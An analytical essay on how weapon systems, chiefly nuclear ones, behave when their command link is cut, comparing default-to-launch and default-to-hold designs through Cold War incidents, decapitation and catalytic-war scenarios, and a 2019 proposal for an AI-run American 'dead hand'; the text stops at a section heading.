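# How adversaries can exploit what a weapon system does when its command link is cut

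## What a weapon does when its commanders fall silent

Nuclear weapons, like many conventional ones, depend on a communications link to the people entitled to order their use. Links fail by accident, and enemies try to break them, so designers have to decide beforehand what the system will do when no human order reaches it. That rule is the system's override default. A default-to-launch system, or dead-man design, fires unless humans keep telling it not to. A default-to-hold system never fires without a fresh, authenticated human order. An enemy can start a war by faking the loss of command to a default-to-launch system, or prevent retaliation by cutting the link to a default-to-hold system.

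In September 1962, while sending nuclear missiles to Cuba, Soviet planners faced the question of what their forces there should do if they lost contact with Moscow. On 8 September, Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky and the chief of the General Staff, Matvei Zakharov, signed *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), which ordered the missile forces to strike the United States "upon signal from Moscow". A second memorandum of the same date covered the smaller, tactical nuclear weapons meant for use against an invasion, of which 98 warheads eventually reached the island. It would have let local commanders use them if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow, according to the National Security Archive (2013), which published the documents. Malinovsky never signed it, but General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said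 thirty years later that commanders had received the same instruction orally before they left for Cuba.

If American troops had landed and its radio had failed, a rocket unit near a Cuban beach might therefore have had to act on a paragraph that staff officers had drafted weeks earlier. On 27 October, Malinovsky changed or clarified the rule. His *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (1962) (both names are code names) barred the Soviet commander in Cuba from using any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow. Units that lost contact were now supposed to hold fire, but this rule existed only on paper. The Archive's researchers believe that the long-range missiles needed codes from Moscow, but that the tactical units had the physical means to fire. American planners discounted the possibility that tactical warheads were on the island. If American forces had invaded and knocked out Soviet communications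 as an ordinary military precaution, they could have met the second condition of the unsigned memorandum without knowing that it existed.

### Orders, links and the always/never dilemma

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, procedures and communications a state uses to fire its nuclear weapons or hold them back. The American network has about 250 separate systems, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, found counts as low as 107, because officials do not agree on what belongs to the network.

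Suppose an enemy launches missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the launch and radars track the missiles, so officers can compare two sources that rely on different physical principles. The officers confer with the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. The president's decision goes out as an Emergency Action Message to bombers, submarines and missile silos, whose crews check that it is genuine before carrying it out. All of this has to happen within minutes. Some equipment exists only in case the rest fails. For example, a converted Boeing 747 can serve as a flying command post if an attack destroys the ones on the ground.

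The override default applies at the far end of this chain, when a crew or a machine is waiting for a message that does not come. The silence there is the same whether the president is dead, the transmitter is wrecked or the receiver is jammed.

Designers of these networks face the always/never dilemma. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains why these demands conflict. Weapons that are ready to fire at a moment's notice, or that trigger automatically, are more likely to go off by accident, but heavy safeguards and disconnection from the command network make weapons easier for an enemy to destroy or disable in a crisis.

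A coded lock on a warhead illustrates the conflict. It serves "never" very well, because a crew cannot fire until someone higher up sends the code. But a commander who is supposed to fire after the capital is destroyed must already hold the code or have a weapon without a lock. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that this commander can then make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. This also weakens civilian control, which they count as a third demand.

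A state can ease the dilemma with spare radio links, drills and backup command posts while messages are still getting through, but once the messages stop, the weapon either fires or it does not.

### Why a link goes quiet

An attacker can silence a weapon's commanders in three broad ways. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. A cyberattack disables or corrupts the computers that carry orders. Decapitation kills or isolates the people who could give orders. A severed link is any break in the path that carries orders, whatever its cause. An induced silence is a loss of contact that an attacker causes while the commanders are still alive and able to decide.

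Governments have prepared to disrupt their enemies' command links. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War program that combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet control over both nuclear and conventional forces. He also stresses that gaining covert control of an enemy's nuclear command, control and communications systems from a distance is hard, and expects mainly other nuclear powers to try. That caution applies less to jamming, because an attacker can drown out the signal to a receiver without breaking into a computer.

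Links also fail without enemy action. Storms bring down lines and masts, equipment wears out, and people make mistakes. Feaver and Geers include sudden illness and natural disaster among the events that could remove a president before he or she had begun to manage a war. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* quotes an April 1962 *New York Times* report of an early case. A key electronic system failed at the center of North American air defense, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, put its stations around the world on alert. Crews rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs onto the runways. The commanding general did not alert the president, because he suspected a signal failure in the warning system. He was right to be suspicious and had the authority to wait, whereas a countdown timer would have kept running.

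Operators cannot always tell an accidental failure from an attack. Parts of the American network date from the 1950s, and Matteucci notes that some of the older systems have lost their design documents or the specialists who understood them, so nobody can be certain whether a glitch is a malfunction or an intrusion. A rule that depends on why contact was lost is therefore hard to apply during the outage.

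### Hold, hand over or fire

Designers can have a weapon system respond in three ways when it loses contact with its commanders. The first is to hold fire. Declared American policy tends to favor this, at least for machines. The Congressional Research Service cites the government's 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decision, and a later act of Congress that refers to "positive human actions" in carrying one out. Neither statement specifies which human may act if the president cannot.

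Another response is predelegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use the weapons they are still in contact with if they cannot reach their superiors. A 1957 American directive, quoted by Feaver and Geers, allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances when there was no time for "a specific decision by the President". According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the Soviet Perimeter system likewise passed authority to a lower-level officer if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. The practice extends to conventional forces. The Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) reported that in March 2026, after drones hit Oman during the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iran's foreign minister said isolated units were acting on earlier "general instructions". The Middle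 East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* casts doubt on this, finding Iran's first salvos too large and coordinated for units acting alone.

The remaining response is to fire. A pure default-to-launch system monitors a keep-alive signal, a regular message showing that commanders are present. If the signal stops, the system starts a countdown and launches its weapons when it reaches zero. The precedents that Schwartz and Horowitz find are only semi-autonomous. The unsigned Cuban memorandum was even further from automatic launch, because it permitted commanders to fire but did not oblige them to, and it required both an American attack and a loss of contact.

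Apart from the middle course, a system that has lost contact can launch or hold. The loss of command counts as true if an attack is under way and has killed or cut off the leaders who would have ordered a reply, and as false if the leaders are alive and want no launch, and only the link has failed.

| | System launches | System holds |
|---|---|---|
| **True loss of command** | The threatened retaliation takes place | An attack goes unanswered: the catastrophe of default-to-hold |
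| **False loss of command** | A war starts by mistake: the catastrophe of default-to-launch | Nothing happens, and technicians repair the link |

Each default is safe in one row and disastrous in the other. Let *p* be the chance that a given silence is false, *W* the harm of a war started by mistake, and *U* the extra harm of leaving a real attack unanswered. Launching does less expected harm than holding only if (1 − *p*) × *U* is greater than *p* × *W*. If the two harms were equal, a state would need to believe that most such silences came from real decapitations before letting silence trigger a launch.

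Two things complicate the sum. First, *U* is hard to estimate because retaliation saves few lives once the attack has landed. The threat of retaliation is useful mainly because it deters attacks, so a default affects how often attacks happen as well as what follows them. Second, *p* is not fixed. Engineers can estimate the rate of equipment faults from past outages, but an adversary who knows the rule can cause a false silence or time a real attack for when the link is down.

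### Missing orders and forged orders

Blocking orders and forging them are different attacks that require different defenses. The standard defense against forged orders is authentication, in which the sender attaches a code that only the real commanders could produce and the receiver ignores any message without it. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) puts cryptographic authentication first among the nuclear safeguards that armed forces could adopt for AI-run weapons, since it makes a force act "only on genuine orders".

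Authentication can test only the messages that arrive, so it cannot help explain a missing order. The silence doesn't show whether the commanders are dead, their signals are jammed, or they see no need to act.

The effect of cutting the command link depends on what the weapon does by default. An attacker can paralyze a default-to-hold system by blocking the genuine launch order, but to make it fire, the attacker has to forge an order and defeat the authentication. An attacker can make a default-to-launch system fire by blocking its keep-alive signal for long enough, but to keep it quiet during a real strike, the attacker has to forge that signal. In both designs, good cryptography protects against forgery but not against blocking, which requires other defenses.

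An adversary can also bypass the codes by faking evidence of an attack, which can lead real commanders to issue a genuine order. Accidents have nearly had the same effect. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, someone wrongly installed a training tape, and an official woke William Perry, then an undersecretary of defense, with news that 200 Soviet missiles were on their way. On another occasion, a 46-cent computer chip failed, and National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told of 220 missiles. Good judgment and luck prevented a disaster both times, but the people involved had a report they could question, which a crew cut off from its commanders does not.

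### The main views

Analysts disagree about which default gives an adversary more to exploit. Some consider default-to-launch more dangerous because silence is easy to cause, hard to interpret and impossible to explain away once missiles have flown. Others consider default-to-hold worse because an enemy who expects decapitation to work has a reason to try it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue on such grounds that the United States needs a "dead hand" of its own. Concern about decapitation can also lead to other remedies. Mahnken, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Report Release Webinar*, warn of a growing threat and call for modernized communications.

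Others reject both extremes and would delegate authority to lower-ranking people under strict conditions. Arceneaux, a political scientist, objects that states which delegate early in a crisis endanger the stability they hope to protect. Another group would make waiting less risky by using forces and command links that can survive an attack. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, argues that an option to delay the response "would make everyone safer". The best choice may also depend on the attacker, since a third party hoping to start a war between two rivals wants a weapon that fires when its link is cut, while a state planning a first strike wants one that waits.

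## The case that defaulting to launch is more dangerous

Analysts who think default-to-launch is the more dangerous rule start from the point that silence is weak evidence of an attack. A keep-alive signal stops if the commanders die, but it also stops if a cable, a relay or a receiver fails, and equipment fails far more often than anyone attacks a capital. If, for illustration, a link suffers one serious outage every ten years and a decapitation attack comes once in a thousand years, then only about one silence in a hundred is caused by an attack, even if every attack silences the link. In the earlier notation, *p* is about 0.99, and launching makes sense only if leaving a real attack unanswered does about a hundred times as much extra harm as starting a war by mistake.

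A crisis makes it more likely that an attack is the reason a command link has gone silent. It also makes people quicker to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. CBS News reported that in May 1967, air force space-weather officers were trying to convince their superiors that a solar storm was disrupting American equipment while Strategic Air Command was putting more aircraft on "ready to launch" status.

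### The outage of 24 November 1961

The best-documented false silence is the incident behind the April 1962 newspaper report that Goldstein and Miller quote. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) reconstructed it for the Washington Star. At about 5 a.m., lights on a signal board at Strategic Air Command's underground headquarters in Omaha indicated a problem with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the radars that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The officers knew that an attack might well begin by destroying those radars, and that missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. They tried to call air defense headquarters in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead.

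They could think of two explanations, a Soviet attack or an equipment fault, and neither seemed likely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence agencies had seen no preparations for a strike and thought the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States and bring about its own destruction. An equipment fault seemed just as unlikely because duplicate and triplicate circuits in theory ruled out a simultaneous failure. General Thomas Power, who led the command, did not wait for an answer. He telephoned his bases and ordered the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and prepare to take off.

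Contact returned after just over four minutes. The radars were unharmed, and nobody had hit Colorado Springs. As a precaution, Power let the bombers keep moving, and twelve and a half minutes after his first order, half of the command's bombers were waiting to take off. He then sent them back to routine alert.

The accounts agree that one fault in one place took down all the lines. Fryklund reported that it occurred at a point where all the backup lines ran together. The Pentagon refused to publish the exact cause, which may be why later accounts differ on it. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which follows a 2013 history by the journalist Eric Schlosser, blames a single AT&T switch and adds that the company had assured the government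 of redundant circuits that it never provided. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, blames a telephone technician's error at a relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs.

They also disagree about how the officers learned the truth. Phillips and the Union of Concerned Scientists say the crew of a bomber circling near the radar at Thule, in Greenland, radioed the station and found that no attack had taken place. Chiles mentions short-wave radio, and Fryklund describes only the return of normal communications. The bomber account is plausible because doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash* says such flights began in 1961 so that a crew could tell an attack from a technical failure if the base's link broke.

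Phillips repeats a common error by listing three radar sites as cut off, including Fylingdales in England. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified official study, shows that Fylingdales did not begin operating until September 1963. Only Clear, in Alaska, and Thule were working in November 1961. According to the same study, one fault could hide both from Omaha because the radars sent their data to Colorado Springs, which passed it on to Omaha.

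The backup circuits made this silence more frightening than a single dead line would have been. If three circuits fail independently, each on one day in a thousand, all three will be down together on one day in a billion. But if all three pass through a relay station that fails on one day in a thousand, they will be down together about that often. An officer who assumes the circuits are independent when they share a relay station will underestimate the chance of an accidental silence by a factor of a million. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables or deceives several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

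A dead-man system that received its keep-alive signal through the same relay station would also have lost contact, and it would have launched if its countdown were three minutes but not if it were ten. The parallel is imperfect, because the outage cut headquarters off from its sensors and from Colorado Springs, while Power could still talk to his bases. But he treated the silence as a possible attack and acted within minutes.

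### Mistakes that cannot be corrected

Power could risk being wrong because he was moving bombers. Fryklund wrote that even if Power had sent them into the air, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. The bombers were in effect a default-to-hold system, because they would have come home if they heard nothing after takeoff.

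That safeguard may have been weaker than the Pentagon claimed. A former technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base later told Phillips that the order first reached the base as the highest level of alert, under which crews would fly straight to their targets without waiting for another message. A correction arrived before any bomber took off. This is one man's recollection, and it conflicts with the official version that Fryklund printed.

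According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, nobody can recall or retarget a missile after launch, and no missile carries a mechanism for destroying itself in flight. The organization mainly criticizes keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning, but its argument applies with more force to a system that fires without any warning. If a weapon holds fire by mistake, its commanders can still order a launch when contact returns, but they cannot undo a mistaken launch.

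In the same terms, waiting is better than launching at once whenever *p* × *r* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, where *r* is the chance that contact returns during the wait if the silence is false, and *D* is the harm that the delay causes if the attack is real. For a force that can survive a first strike, *D* is much smaller than *U*, the harm of never answering at all. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a projection in a Soviet document that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that those would destroy 80 targets in the United States. *D* is much larger for a state whose missiles or command posts would not last an hour, so the argument from irreversible error is weaker for such a state.

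The calculation supports a long countdown as much as it supports default-to-hold. But a long countdown works best against accidents, because technicians eventually repair a fault. The 1961 outage lasted about four minutes, and in 2010 a wrongly installed circuit card cut a launch center off from 50 American missiles for nearly an hour. An outage caused by an attacker lasts as long as the attacker can sustain it. A longer countdown makes the attacker sustain it for longer, but an attacker who learns the setting also knows how long the outage has to last.

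### Removing the person who can doubt

The officers in Omaha knew things that no keep-alive signal carries, such as the state of Soviet preparations and the size of the Soviet arsenal. Similar knowledge had helped a year earlier, on 5 October 1960, when the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at the air defense center in Colorado. According to the Air Defense Command study, officers there treated the alarm as false because the computers never predicted where any missiles would land. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack hard to believe.

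The most cited Soviet case dates from 26 September 1983, when satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellites were working properly but had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. Procedure required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He reported a false alarm, partly on instinct and partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers his judgment the strongest safety link in the chain. Podvig describes a more forgiving system, in which Soviet leaders could have responded to an alarm by enabling their launch network but were then supposed to wait for confirmation, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before ordering a strike.

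Background knowledge matters even more when the link is cut and there is no report to question. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Unal and Lewis (2018) conclude from past near misses that human judgment is vital and that states should not remove human responsibility where people and machines interact. They also warn of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without question.

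Automation bias limits what a human safeguard can do. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND study of accidental nuclear war, considers the officer who would make the final decision in the Soviet Perimeter system. Sealed in a bunker, this officer would have little information beyond the system's own reports of explosions and dead links. The officer could refuse to fire, but would have few grounds to do so. Including a person makes a dead-man design much safer only if that person can independently check what has happened.

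### Catalytic attack

The false silence could be an accident or the work of the enemy that the weapons were built to deter. It could also be a catalytic attack, an act by a third party meant to make two other states fight each other. Donald Kobe's *A Theory of Catalytic War* (1962) and Henry Rowen's *Catalytic Nuclear War* (1985) addressed the idea during the Cold War, when people worried that a smaller power might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a war. Many analysts thought such an attack unworkable.

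A third party that wants to trick one country into attacking another has to make its victim believe that an attack has begun, blame the wrong country, and retaliate before anyone discovers the truth. Leaders who still have working telephones can call the accused country, look for incoming missiles, or wait. If the victim has a default-to-launch system, the third party only has to make the signal stop. The system's designers chose the targets in advance, so the third party doesn't have to persuade anyone to blame the wrong country, and the countdown limits the time for discovering the mistake.

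The political scientist James Johnson has revived the theory of catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between others. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that this is becoming a more accessible and plausible option for a third party than acquiring or building a nuclear weapon. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* makes a similar case. It accepts that such an attack is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but predicts that AI will lower that barrier, above all by making it easier to manipulate the information leaders rely on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports Johnson's concern that such groups could also damage command links, warning satellites and radars.

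Most of this work is about deceiving people with fake news or false data. Neither is needed to trigger a weapon that launches when its link goes silent, so AI matters less to an attack on it than the strength of the link does. Johnson also argued in War on the Rocks that autonomous systems could do without the vulnerable data links between weapons and their operators, which might ease states' fear of decapitation. Removing the link would keep attackers from cutting it, but commanders could no longer recall the weapon.

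A small group has already cut part of a nuclear command network. According to Chiles, members of the "American Republican Army" dynamited three microwave towers in the western United States on 28 May 1961. The explosions interrupted Strategic Air Command's alert network, and officials briefly feared Soviet sabotage, which most analysts expected to precede a first strike. The attackers were Americans, and Chiles does not suggest that they wanted to start a war with the Soviet Union. He does think the attack may have added to the alarm in Omaha six months later.

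A fairly weak attacker can therefore fake a silence, at least if the link is poorly protected. Faking a nuclear attack as well is much harder. Barrett imagines terrorists exploding one nuclear weapon near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later, during a crisis in which cyberattacks and heavy traffic are already disrupting Russian communications. The Russian officer in the bunker feels the second blast and sees that the links to headquarters are dead, but does not know that Washington was hit too. Barrett also considers a third country, such as China, that attacks Russia with explosives and disrupts its communications at nearly the same time. Perimeter would treat that combination as an American strike. But he expects, or at least hopes, that Russian officers would allow for this possibility, and he cites earlier work that estimated that nuclear terrorists were unlikely, compared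 with other causes, to set off an early-warning false alarm.

### Triggers that need more than silence

Defenders of automatic retaliation reply that no sensible designer would let a weapon fire just because it lost contact with its commanders. By Podvig's account, Perimeter required advance authorization from the leadership, confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the high command. He also writes that Soviet leaders discussed a fully automatic mode but never used it. A system with Perimeter's three conditions would not have launched because of the 1961 outage, the dynamited towers or any broken cable.

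Defenders of dead-man systems can add that a reliable design might prevent some mistaken wars. Leaders who fear losing their weapons in a first strike may feel they have to launch as soon as radars show incoming missiles. If they trust a backup system to retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Barrett attributes a version of this argument to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair and accepts it, provided the system is very hard to fool.

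Extra conditions help only if no single event can satisfy them all, and American experience with explosion sensors shows how hard that is to arrange. A declassified NORAD history records that a "bomb alarm" network began operating on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the Thule and Clear radars. A sensor that lost contact showed yellow at command posts, and one that detected a nuclear flash showed red. When a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States in November 1965, Phillips writes, two sensors showed red because of circuit errors. To a few people, the blackout therefore looked like a loss of contact together with nuclear explosions. The Office of Emergency Planning's command center went on full alert, although the military apparently did not.

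A more serious accident on 21 January 1968 involved one of the bombers that watched over Thule to help distinguish an attack from a fault. It caught fire, and the crew bailed out before they could report the emergency. The aircraft crashed on the ice about seven miles offshore, where the conventional explosives in its nuclear bombs went off. According to Phillips, designers could not then guarantee that such an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. If there had been a nuclear explosion, the bomb alarm would have shown red, and the base's direct radio link and its relay through the bomber would both have gone dead, giving all the evidence of an attack.

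Accidents of this kind are still far rarer than outages. Barrett lists meteorites among the things that could fool explosion sensors, and reports that an asteroid explodes somewhere on Earth with the force of at least 20 kilotons about once a year. A rough calculation suggests that this would happen within 50 kilometers of Moscow about once in 65,000 years, and a launch would also require the command links to fail at about the same time. Requiring proof of an explosion therefore removes nearly all the danger from ordinary faults, and it prevents a saboteur who can only cut a link from triggering a launch.

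Requiring both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact protects much less against an attacker who can explode a nuclear weapon near the capital, since the blast could also cut the links. The chance of meeting both conditions falsely is the chance of a misleading explosion multiplied by the chance that such an explosion is accompanied by a loss of contact, which may be close to one. Someone who could corrupt the explosion sensors would not need a bomb, and Barrett warns that keeping such a network off the internet does not put it out of an attacker's reach. Conventional war also weakens the safeguard. If bombing or jamming has already cut the command links, the loss-of-contact condition is met before any nuclear weapon explodes, and the decision to launch then depends on the sensors and whoever is watching them.

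## The case that defaulting to hold is more dangerous

A force that defaults to hold can survive an attack undamaged and still do nothing, because its crews are waiting for an order that nobody is left to send. To stop that order, an enemy would have to kill or isolate a few people, or break the links between them and their forces, whereas disarming a large nuclear power by destroying its weapons would mean hitting hundreds of missile silos, catching the bombers on the ground and finding every submarine at sea.

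If retaliation would do the attacker damage *R*, and the chance that the order to retaliate gets through is *g*, the attacker can expect damage of *g* × *R*. Halving *g* therefore helps the attacker as much as destroying half the victim's weapons. If a few dozen warheads could bring *g* close to zero, the size of the victim's arsenal would hardly matter, and a rival who believed this would have a reason to strike first. In *The Three-Body Problem*, Edelman (2026), a former head of policy at the Pentagon, calls decapitation the only plausible theory of victory in nuclear war. He says that Russia and China are both acquiring weapons that could be used for such an attack, but does not claim that either intends one.

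The vulnerable state has its own reason to strike first. Blair (2014) argues in *MAD Fiction* that Cold War planners in Washington and Moscow doubted their ability to retaliate so much that they came to prefer attacking preemptively, while their leaders and communications were still intact. If Blair is right, a rule meant to prevent hasty launches can encourage them, because leaders who expect an attack to paralyze them are tempted to fire first. Neither government struck first, even during the Cuban missile crisis, so the fear of paralysis alone did not outweigh the fear of nuclear war.

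### How few people and links there may be

If an American president dies, the power to order a nuclear strike passes down a legal line of succession, but somebody still has to find the successor and connect him or her to the forces within minutes. Drills of such emergency procedures have gone wrong even with no enemy interfering. In February 1977, Edelman writes, Zbigniew Brzezinski tested the plan for evacuating President Jimmy Carter. The helicopter came late, and the organizers could not find most of the other officials who were supposed to leave. In another drill, several senior commanders failed to reach their secure telephones in time to join a call with the defense secretary.

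Yale professor Paul Bracken's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (2020) describes similar failures on 11 September 2001. Air defense commanders asked three times for someone from the Federal Aviation Administration to join an emergency conference call. The official who joined, 14 minutes after the first request, knew nothing about emergency procedures. When Vladimir Putin sought reassurance about the raised American alert level, the White House could not reach President George W. Bush to answer him. The hijackers had no nuclear weapons and were not trying to disrupt communications.

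A long chain of fairly reliable steps may still be unreliable. The physicist Ashton Carter, later a secretary of defense, illustrated this in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985) with an imaginary limited nuclear war in which each step had an arbitrary 10 percent chance of going wrong. Soviet forces had to carry out the attack their leaders intended, American sensors had to describe it correctly, American leaders had to interpret it correctly, and their orders had to reach American forces. The chance that all four steps went as planned was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The same multiplication applies to any chain whose steps can fail independently.

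The Minuteman force has a safeguard against the loss of launch crews. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles. According to Blair, who once served on such a crew, a single crew can launch all 50 after a delay of at least 30 minutes if the other four are dead or do not veto the launch, so silence counts as consent. But the surviving crew is supposed to wait for a genuine order from above, so the safeguard does not cover the loss of the president.

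### What the Cold War studies found

The most precise estimate of American vulnerability dates from early 1961, when, Edelman recounts, the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group briefed the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara. The group calculated that 35 Soviet missiles aimed at 14 sites would have at least a 90 percent chance of destroying the entire senior political and military command of the nuclear forces. A single event could have killed the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and nearly all of the president's legal successors. McNamara wrote to President Kennedy that the command network was "highly vulnerable in almost every link".

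One remedy was to keep a command post moving. From February 1961 to July 1990, Strategic Air Command always had an aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air with a general aboard. An extra command post with an independent 50 percent chance of surviving would have cut the attacker's chance of destroying the whole command from 90 to 45 percent. But the aircraft protected the links better than it protected the president, and the general could properly order retaliation only with authority that the president had granted in advance.

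Soviet officers had also been writing about the value of American and NATO command systems as targets since the late 1950s, according to CIA analysts (1975). By the early 1980s, American scholars were discussing the problem openly. The political scientist John Steinbruner published the article *Nuclear Decapitation* in the winter of 1981–82, and Bracken published a book on nuclear command in 1983. The New York Review of Books quoted Bracken's view that the greatest change in nuclear forces over the previous 20 years was a shift to "tight coupling" between warning and response. Tight coupling helped forces react before an attack reached them, but left less time to question the warning.

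*Strategic Command and Control* (Blair, 1985) considered a surprise attack that left the command network unable to reach either the decision-makers or the units that would carry out their decisions. Blair concluded that this weakness ruled out effective retaliation and invited a Soviet first strike. He also wrote a study of decapitation for Congress, which Pentagon officials classified so highly that he was not allowed to read it, according to Time's *Defense*. The classification suggests that they took the problem seriously, but it also meant that outside experts could not check his assumptions.

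According to Ashton Carter, a missile from a submarine just off the coast could reach the president's command plane at its base within 10 minutes, and the crew would need several of those minutes to board, start the engines and take off. A larger attack would target radio antennas, telephone switching centers and the ground stations that control satellites. One nuclear explosion several hundred kilometers up could spread an electromagnetic pulse over the whole country, although engineers could not reliably predict how much equipment it would disable. Carter thought even a simple, prearranged retaliation would be difficult to guarantee. But he thought better equipment could make an attacker unsure of success, which may be enough to deter an attack even if some links would break.

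Ronald Reagan's administration invested in that kind of uncertainty. Edelman describes a March 1982 exercise in which Reagan watched red dots marking Soviet nuclear strikes cover a map of the United States. His staff then grouped cabinet secretaries with experienced officials in teams that would scatter to secret locations in a crisis, making it likelier that at least one successor would survive. The Pentagon planned to make command equipment more mobile, shield it from nuclear effects and add other ways to send messages. According to Bracken, officials also clarified how to determine who was still alive and entitled to take charge.

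Edelman finds that interest in such measures rises after a scare and then fades, partly because the armed services would rather spend on their own aircraft and ships. He thinks the danger has returned. In 2021 China tested what appears to have been a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit before gliding to its target, and Russia seems to be developing a nuclear-armed satellite. Both countries know where the fixed backup command posts are. In 2019 a bird strike grounded one of the aircraft that relay orders to American submarines. The measures Edelman wants all keep the decision with a person, and they include newer flying command posts, and evacuation drills that the government publicizes so that rivals expect the orders to go out.

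### Weak retaliation instead of none

An attack on communications can be useful even if it only makes the victim's retaliation "ragged", the modest aim Bracken describes. During the Cold War, American planners expected a Soviet attack on communications to accompany strikes on missiles, bombers and submarines in port. The surviving forces would then retaliate at less than full strength. Many American war games opened with a nuclear attack on Washington and high-altitude explosions over Nebraska, which knocked out the power and telephone networks.

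An attacker can make retaliation ragged by disrupting only some of the links, so that some units receive the order late and others never receive it. How much this helps the attacker depends on what the retaliation was supposed to achieve. Edelman notes that by the late 1950s American war plans had become so complex that they needed careful timing and exact bomber routes. A few missing units could spoil a plan like that. A threat to destroy cities is more robust because the weapons don't need to arrive together, so the attacker might save many of its missile bases and still lose its largest cities.

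A ragged response could also be hard to stop. American military leaders had suggested that the United States might attack the Soviet leadership, and Ashton Carter asked who would then be left to help end the war. A Soviet government that had killed the American president would face the same problem, because surviving American units might keep firing after both countries wanted to stop.

Bracken's later work does not support the claim that decapitation would leave the United States helpless. In 2020 he wrote that if the only goal is to retaliate, the country can very probably do so. He worries more that American forces plan to attack their enemies' communications without thinking through how those enemies might react.

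### The proposal for an American automated response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin taught nuclear strategy to military officers. In their 2019 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they doubted that better communications would be enough. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the time to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six. In that time, sensors have to detect the attack, the president has to decide, and the order has to go out. Cruise missiles that are hard to see on radar could also destroy parts of the command network before anyone noticed them.

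Lowther and McGiffin considered building forces that could absorb a surprise attack and then retaliate, for example by moving missiles on roads and railways. They conceded that this might deter an enemy, but it meant accepting many American deaths and possibly the loss of the country's leaders. It would also require radical changes to a modernization program already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. They called a second option, striking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack, antithetical to American values. A third was to place missiles close to rivals, to give them as little time to react as Washington had and push them toward arms control, but a single nuclear power could block this plan by refusing to negotiate.

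They leaned toward automation because it dealt directly with the shortage of time. The president would decide in advance how to answer different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch. The article is more cautious than its title. It acknowledges that AI has failed many times, and that a machine cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars as a Go program learns from repeated games. It also says that its main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chooses.

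The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) pointed to "eerie similarities" between Lowther and McGiffin's system and the Soviet Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that their system, unlike Dead Hand, would assess the incoming threat and choose the response itself. It would not be a pure dead-man design, because it would react to evidence of an attack rather than a missing keep-alive signal. An enemy could not paralyze it by killing the president or trigger it just by cutting a cable. But an enemy who could fake a convincing attack might trigger it, and nobody would have time to question the evidence.

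### The critics' replies

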